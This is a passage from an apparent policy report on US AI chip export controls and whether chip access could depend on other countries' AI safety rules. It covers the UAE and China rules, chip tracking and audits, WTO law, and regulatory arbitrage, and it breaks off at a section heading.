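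Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would repeal it. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. Nobody therefore knows whether a larger quota would have persuaded any government to change its policies.

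### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries, an approach the Biden administration had found slow. According to the Carnegie article, Biden officials spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE's government.

The United States and the UAE signed a technology agreement in May 2025, and BIS wrote the agreement's chip terms into regulation in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies do not qualify automatically. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight American companies that qualify automatically, along with their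 subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also qualified, but only for 270 days. If they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. BIS would then judge them, like other Emirati firms, on US security and foreign policy interests and on their record of following export rules. Becoming US companies would make the owners of the chips more directly subject to US law, and the UAE would not have to change its own laws.

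BIS gave mostly strategic and commercial reasons for trusting the UAE, including cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, some of it in AI. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati company. But its explanation of the rule does not set an amount that the UAE must invest for each chip it receives, so outsiders have no formula to check.

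One of BIS's reasons resembles jurisdictional certification. BIS said the UAE had become a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and the bureau keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities. American officials thus assessed a foreign government's export controls, though not its AI regulator, before easing its access to chips. Saudi Arabia, which had also been under US chip licensing since 2023, gained nothing from the July rule.

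A safety condition would have to compete with Washington's other aims. The Carnegie article lists possible demands in bilateral deals, including lower tariffs, higher military spending, less investment in China and looser regulation of American technology companies. Because of that last demand, the threat that O'Keefe and Belfield would use to strengthen AI regulation could also be used to weaken it. The UAE deal has also used up much of the leverage there. Because *p*<sub>0</sub> is already close to 1 for the approved recipients, the United States could enforce a new safety condition only by threatening to take away access it has already granted.

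### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this change to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

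Most of the conditions protected American buyers. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

The Chinese recipient had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter had to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips in the United States before export, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory could test a sample from each batch.

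The testing rule also gave the US government a way to charge for the sales. The new policy covered only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan had to enter the country before it went to China. The policy coincided with higher US tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A tariff on chips entering the country can work as a fee on their later sale. The chips may have been routed through the United States for this reason, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

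A fee on chip exports gives the supplier government a financial reason to approve sales. If the government earned 1 unit of revenue per chip, suspending a buyer of 200,000 chips for weak regulation would lose it 200,000 units, on top of the exporter's lost profit. The fee would therefore make a safety condition more expensive to enforce.

Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China, but the route remained open in law.

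### The rules of 2026

In March 2026, the Commerce Department was considering draft rules that would have required US approval for AI chip purchases abroad, with scrutiny depending on the size of the order. Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal* reports that the department denied reviving the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Critics warned that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers.

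The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding the existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from listed countries. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

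Suppose a data centre in Spain has 10,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. Those 800 amount to 12.6 million TPP, so the rule applies. Because the licence requirement attaches to the data centre, the supplier would apparently need a licence even for new chips that Spanish customers will use. The data centre's operator may therefore decide that one large Chinese customer is not worth the licensing burden.

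An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings that share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if the operator later begins to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, it needs permission for the change of use. Data centres that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

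**Customer checks.** BIS has little direct contact with a Spanish data centre's customers, so it works through the supplier. The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether companies from listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers indirect customers, such as a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

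Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier files a report. But Katten points out that BIS says in its explanation of the rule that operators serving recommendation systems will need a licence after 90 days. BIS has not said how it will decide applications under the data centre control. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the missing criteria among the rule's unanswered questions.

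Sales of advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of resale (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now require a licence, whatever the buyer's intended use. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS considers how the sale affects US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and whether its government helps BIS enforce American rules. BIS can add other countries to the list. If a government tolerates evasion, Commerce may also impose import restrictions or add organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

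Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence to receive chips in the five countries if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS. The monthly reports list the companies involved, the final destination, and the model, performance and number of chips. Microsoft could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips.

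Most shipments to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. The recipients approved in July still don't need one, but they remain subject to the data centre control. If G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its status would not exempt its suppliers from that control.

A country could try to avoid these controls by designing its own chips and hiring a foreign foundry to make them. The November rule requires foundries and packaging plants to get licences for certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised, so they need BIS's approval.

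The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, its security programme for data centres and its controls on model weights. The United States has therefore moved closer to O'Keefe's proposal on cloud computing but further from it on model weights.

| Instrument | Access depends on | Any condition on the buyer state's AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Country group, quantity, data centre security, cooperation with Washington | No |
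| UAE rule, July 2026 | Strategic ties, export controls and the identity of the recipient | No |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | American supply, volume, laboratory tests and customer checks | No |
| Draft rules, March 2026 | US approval, with scrutiny varying by order size | None reported |
| Data centre control, November 2026 | Computing power provided to companies from listed countries | No |
| Five-country control, November 2026 | Security, export controls and cooperation with BIS | No |

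### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the trigger equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

To compare this with the training thresholds in AI safety laws, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. At 40% utilisation, 760 of them running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) perform

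760 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and one-fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold used in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The same chips would need about 380 days to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. They would take 38 days to pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Trager and colleagues suggested.

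| Limit on chips | H100 equivalents | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 data centre trigger | 760 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Diffusion Rule, small-order exemption | 1,700 | 5.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Diffusion Rule, basic cap for a country | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Diffusion Rule, cap with a government arrangement | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Diffusion Rule, approved national company | 320,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

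These figures assume one developer uses all the chips for a single model, which is unrealistic for a whole country. Utilisation varies, and training at 8-bit precision could roughly double the totals. Even then, 760 chips would stay below the EU threshold after 90 days.

The trigger is low because BIS wants to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, including for running finished models. Safety thresholds based on training do not measure that use. A Chinese company can therefore trigger the licence requirement without training anything that the safety laws cover. Conversely, a Brazilian company could rent 50,000 H100s in Spain and use them to exceed every threshold in those laws without triggering the data centre control, because Brazil is not on the list of embargoed countries.

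### What a safety condition would have to say

The five-country control already requires American officials to judge how well another government enforces its export rules. BIS could add the quality of that government's frontier AI regulation as another factor. This would take only a few words, but licensing officials would have no standard for applying them, and a foreign government would not know what to change.

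Carnegie's article recommends keeping the terms for better access somewhat vague to preserve bargaining power. Vague terms may help in a negotiation over trade or security, where the United States wants the best offer it can get. But a common safety standard needs published requirements, because a government is more likely to pass an unpopular law if it can be sure of getting better access in return. Publishing the requirements also makes it harder for the supplier to refuse a country over an unrelated dispute.

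A workable condition might read as follows:

If a shipment would bring a recipient's holdings above 25 million TPP, the licensing authority will presume approval when the recipient's country holds a current certificate under the common standard for frontier AI regulation, and denial when it does not. If a country's certificate lapses, recipients there may keep their chips, but the authority will not approve more until the country regains it.

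Twenty-five million TPP equals about 1,580 H100s, which could train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in roughly six months. A standard based on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could allow ten times as many chips. The authority would have to count companies under the same owner together, or buyers could evade the limit through shell organisations, as they could have under the Diffusion Rule. It would also have to lower the limit as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

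A downgrade is easier to impose if the country can keep its existing chips, because nobody has to remove or switch off equipment. The US aviation ratings similarly let airlines keep existing flights after a downgrade. But a country that already had enough chips to train a dangerous model would only be prevented from getting more. For serious violations, the supplier could instead restrict maintenance, software updates or the use of existing chips, if it had the legal power and the technical means.

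The condition would also have to specify which country's regulator counts, because a developer in an uncertified country could rent chips in a certified one. The November rule offers a model, because it applies to customers based on where they and their parent companies are headquartered. A safety condition could require certificates for both the data centre's country and the developer's home country. The exemption for American companies would also have to end. Otherwise, an American company could rent chips to local developers from a large data centre in a country with no AI regulator.

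Conditions are harder to apply to government use. The UAE's armed forces can receive advanced chips without a licence, and none of the main proposals would give a civilian AI regulator authority over them. The condition could exclude military buyers or require a separate promise from their government about how they will use the chips. Suppliers that sell chips to friendly armies for strategic reasons would probably resist either requirement.

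### Whether trade law would allow it

The main World Trade Organization treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally prohibits governments from restricting exports except through duties, taxes and other charges. A licence that officials can refuse counts as a restriction. The treaty also requires a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country to give the same advantage to similar goods bound for every other member. On their face, most of these chip controls conflict with both rules. For example, letting UAE agencies buy chips without a licence while requiring one for Malaysian agencies treats two WTO members differently.

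A supplier would therefore need an exception. The security exception lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, in cases that include military supplies and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government can decide for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian trade but ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

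China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States could defend them by pointing to its military rivalry with China. It would have far more trouble calling a friendly country's weak AI regulator an emergency in international relations. A supplier might argue that models trained in that country could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would need evidence about the country's data centres and developers.

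The exception for protecting human life and health fits AI safety better. It does not require an emergency, but it bars arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions. A dispute about shrimp shows what this could mean for certification. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the United States for demanding essentially the same programme everywhere and for negotiating seriously with only some countries. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that were equally effective, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

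The shrimp ban is only an indirect precedent, because it restricted imports and relied on an exception for natural resources. But it suggests that suppliers could make trade depend on another government's regulation if they accepted different laws that worked equally well and offered every country the same route to approval. Striking a private bargain with the UAE while holding Malaysia to a strict test would be much harder to defend.

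Suppliers would also have to regulate their own developers, or their export controls could look like industrial policy. In 2014, China lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China had defended the quotas as conservation, but the WTO found that they served industrial policy. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it would invite the same suspicion if it withheld chips on safety grounds.

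Renting computing power is trade in services, which a separate WTO agreement covers. That agreement has its own rules on equal treatment and exceptions for security and health, so a government that put a safety condition on cloud access would also have to justify it there.

Losing a WTO case might not force a supplier to change its policy. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block most rulings by appealing. The legal arguments matter more for persuading allies to join. Japan and the EU depend on trade rules to protect their own exporters, and would more easily support a published standard that suppliers also followed than a set of deals negotiated in Washington.

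## How chips and rented computing are tracked

A supplier can make chip sales depend on a country's AI regulation only if it knows what happens to the chips after the sale. A buyer in a certified country could pass the chips on to someone in an uncertified country, or keep them and rent computing time to a developer there. No single method detects both, so the proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Status in December 2026 |
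|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who should hold each chip | Whether the holder still has it | Proposal |
| Custody records | Who last confirmed having the chip | False entries that both parties agree on | Companies' own sales records |
| Physical audit | Whether particular chips are at a site | Who uses them, and where they go after the visit | In use |
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | The exact building and the user | In use on some Nvidia chips, but not required by law |
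| Customer check | Who rents the computing power | Chips that developers own themselves | US rules require some checks |

### Registries and chain of custody

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. One is a registry, which would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to the data centre and then to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so governments could register chips at the plant. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Belfield's phased plan begins with registration.

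The identifier has to be built into the chip, because a printed serial number identifies only the label it is printed on. Nvidia already builds secret cryptographic keys into the H100, so the chip can prove its identity by signing a message.

A chain of custody is a record of every handover. Each seller would report the delivery and each buyer the receipt. If a distributor reports receiving 1,000 chips and its customers report receiving 960, investigators know that the distributor last held the other 40. But if the seller and buyer both lie, their reports can still match. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose keeping the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes old entries hard to change but does not prevent false new ones.

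### Random audits

To test the registry, auditors could pick chips at random and check that they are where the records place them. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing, each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding the chip in place. The probability that *m* checks find at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *p* = 1% and *m* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

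| Share of registered chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on how many chips the country has. Auditors can therefore use small samples in large countries, but they are less likely to detect a given number of missing chips there. In a country with 100,000 registered H100s, a 1% gap is 1,000 chips, more than the 760 that trigger the US data centre control. If 1,000 chips are missing in a country with a million, the gap is only 0.1%, and a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of finding it.

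The formula assumes that every registered chip is equally likely to be picked, that auditors can always recognise the right chip, and that the owner cannot prepare for the visit. Travel costs make the first assumption hard to meet. If 100 data centres hold equal numbers of chips, a random sample of 300 would take auditors to about 95 of them. Visiting ten and checking 30 chips at each would be much cheaper. But if all the missing chips came from one data centre, the auditors would have only a 10% chance of visiting it.

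A gap also does not prove that anyone diverted a chip, because chips fail and staff make mistakes. If 0.5% of entries are wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of containing at least one such error. Regulators would need to decide in advance how many gaps justify a full count.

Even a perfect audit result does not show whether a country has unregistered chips, because auditors draw their sample from the registry. A country could account for all 100,000 of its registered chips and still have another 50,000 unlisted ones. These might predate the registry or come from a foundry in a country outside the agreement. To find them, governments would need other evidence, such as factory output, trade statistics and electricity use. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other uses such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published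 an error rate for it.

### Checking location remotely

Auditors can also ask a data centre's staff to show them the chips over video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says this takes fewer resources than a visit but is easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage.

Another method checks a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

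Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, so it cannot be in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China. It might be there, or in Malaysia on a slow connection. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, but a slow one does not show that it has moved.

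Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that these location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. It may not be enough to identify the country if the chip is in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres just across the water from Singapore.

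The method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that the software and several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. However, Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who has the chip in hand might extract the secret key. They propose recognising each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

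Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to delay checks, so custody records have to cover that period. IAPS suggests using these checks routinely and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

### What Nvidia has deployed

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software supports the H100's generation and the two that followed, but only the newer two can prove cryptographically that the hardware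 is genuine.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, probably a few per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at most. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for non-compliance or a start date for the requirement. The number of chips covered is a poor measure of deterrence, because the customers most willing to install a tracking tool are probably the least likely to divert chips.

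### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, US law did not yet require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the same defence package as the MATCH Act.

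The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. Commerce could rely on periodic audits and never require a chip to report its location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the wording. Commerce could fix this in its rules.

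The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests Foster is right that basic tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show whether tracking would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

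### Who is using the chips

A company in another country can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays in its registered location. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 podcast, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that China could remotely access almost a million H100 equivalents in Southeast Asian data centres. He estimated that the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China was about the same size.

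In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose adapting a banking rule for cloud providers. Providers would verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of compute, keep records, and report customers that match a risk profile set by the government.

Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP without seeing a customer's code. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, so a model at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours to train. If a customer buys 2.5 million chip-hours from each of three providers, no provider can tell from its own records that the total has passed the threshold. To detect this, someone must combine the three providers' records. The customer checks in the US rule of November 2026 do not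 combine records, because they only screen for companies from embargoed countries.

Providers can also try to recognise AI training from a job's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to disguise the jobs. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag 95 training jobs and, wrongly, 495 others.

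None of this covers developers that own their chips. A meter built into each chip could count its operations wherever the chip was, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the meter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

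According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), controls on remote access require governments to track how companies accumulate and use compute over time, rather than check individual shipments. This takes far more continuous work from regulators and providers.

### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100 equivalents had entered China in breach of US controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. It excludes rented computing outside China.

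Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts from public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, discounts them because many are unproven and some chips may never have arrived, and then scales up for undiscovered cases. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000.

The largest source of uncertainty about how many chips have been diverted to China is the share of diversion that has been discovered. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25%, but it considers 10% possible. For example, if the known cases brought 130,000 H100 equivalents into China, the total would be 520,000 if that share is 25% and 1.3 million if it is 10%.

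Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year. Zakaria estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

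Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale diversion, though two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit.

In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of chips insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026, in Spanish). This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, in which publicly alleged diversion alone equals about a quarter of the compute China imported legally or made itself.

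### Enforcement capacity

Tracking requires staff to follow up on every missing chip and slow reply, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. In the earlier example, auditors visited about 95 data centres in one country. If each visit took two inspectors one week, a single round would need about four full-time inspectors for a year, and auditing thirty such countries would need roughly 125. Investigating their findings would take additional staff.

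The US Senate has passed a bill to bring BIS more information from insiders. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, so the bill would also add to its investigators' workload.

### What allied regulators would have to share

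When a chip moves from Malaysia to Japan, Malaysia's regulator has to record its departure and Japan's has to record its arrival. If they compare identifiers, they will also notice any chip that appears in both registries. They would also need to exchange audit results and, because a developer can rent from providers in several countries, customers' chip-hours.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive because rivals can use a developer's chip count and chip-hours to estimate how large a model it may be training. Regulators could replace company names with codes and reveal a name only when records conflict or a customer's total passes a threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, in which special hardware in data centres would collect evidence and a jointly verified data centre would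 analyse it without exposing the underlying data. Ansari notes that the protected computing mode on Nvidia's H100 does not yet work across several chips, while frontier training uses thousands.

Governments may also object to foreign software inside their data centres. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, and that Nvidia denies they could. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that critics rejected because the US government could obtain the keys. A location check reveals much less, but the buyer still has to trust whoever writes the software and runs the servers. Members of an agreement could operate the landmark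 servers jointly, and each national regulator could keep its own data and share only failed checks.

Switching chips off remotely would be far more contentious than checking their location. Nvidia argued in 2025 that a kill switch would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Ansari expects many states to refuse hardware that a foreign government could disable. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause specifying that the bill does not require a kill switch. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. A government that accepts location checks today may reasonably worry that the United States will later ask for licence checks too.

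## How firms and states exploit differences between national rules

A developer that finds one country's AI rules too expensive may be able to do the same work under another's. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under weaker rules, and it is often legal. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe a form called "avoision", in which a company obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. One of their examples is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that exist only for research, so a company might keep calling a commercial project research for as long as it could.

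Companies can change where they train models, have their headquarters or sell. Governments can weaken their rules to attract them.

| Form of arbitrage | Example | What chip controls can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a training run | A developer builds its next cluster in a country without safety rules | A lot, because the cluster needs thousands of new chips |
| Renting computing abroad | A developer rents chips in a foreign data centre | Something, if the conditions of sale cover the data centre's customers |
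| Changing legal home | A developer moves its headquarters but keeps using the same data centres | Little |
| Withholding a product | A developer sells a model everywhere except in the strictest market | Nothing |
| Weakening national rules | A government drops its testing requirements to attract data centres | A lot, if the country would lose its certificate |

Chip controls hardly affect a finished model. A company could train a model in a strict country, copy it to a few servers in a lax one and sell access over the internet. If the developer publishes the weights, people can download them almost anywhere.

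Governments can restrict a model that its developer still runs by giving the developer orders, but such orders cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, which locked Europeans out of them, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off all access because it could not reliably exclude foreign nationals.

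A compute haven is easier to stop because it needs a steady supply of new chips, which an importer state can't provide by itself. The state can provide the other two requirements, weak oversight and plenty of electricity.

### When a company would move

Let *S* be the compliance cost a company saves by relocating, *M* the cost of moving, *V* the value of the chips it could lose, and *q* the probability that suppliers cut it off. Relocating pays if

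*S* > *M* + *q* × *V*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company saves $200 million, pays $50 million to move and has $2 billion at stake. If *q* is 5%, it expects to lose $100 million worth of chips. Leaving then costs $150 million in all, so it goes. If *q* is 10%, leaving costs $250 million and the company stays. The break-even probability is

(200 − 50) ÷ 2,000 = 7.5%.

With this much at stake, even a fairly unlikely cut-off would keep the company at home. But the company loses its chips only if someone notices the move, the main supplier acts, and the other suppliers also refuse to sell to it. If the chances of these are 60%, 40% and 50%, *q* is 12% and the company stays. If the main supplier acts only 20% of the time, perhaps because it values the sales or the host country is an ally, *q* falls to 6% and the company leaves, even though the law is the same.

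Companies can judge *q* from how suppliers enforce their existing controls. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close military ties bought Nvidia H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The Emirati company G42, by contrast, evidently believed the threat of losing access to Nvidia chips. Under US pressure in 2024, it sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms to keep buying the chips and receive $1.5 billion from Microsoft, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* recounts.

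The value at stake is also smaller than the price of the hardware, because a company that cannot buy chips keeps its money. The Decoder reports that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, which would cost more than $2.5 billion. If chips costing $2.5 billion would have earned their user 20% more than that, losing them costs $500 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even probability quadruples to 30%.

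Letting a country keep its existing chips after it loses its certificate similarly gives companies less reason to fear a downgrade. A company that had already received three-quarters of a $2 billion stake would have only $500 million left to lose.

Compliance costs are also very uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite two estimates for the AI Act: up to €400,000 to make some systems compliant, and up to 17% of development costs. No company would spend $50 million on moving to save €400,000, but 17% of a $1.2 billion project is $204 million, slightly more than the saving in the example.

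A government that considers weakening its rules has more to lose than a single company, because losing its certificate would cut off new chips to every data centre in the country. If weaker rules would bring in $300 million and the country's future chip purchases are worth $6 billion to it, a more than 5% chance of being cut off should deter it. Companies already in the country would also have a reason to lobby against the change, since a newcomer's bargain with the government could cut off their chip supply.

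### Evidence from shipping, tax and banking

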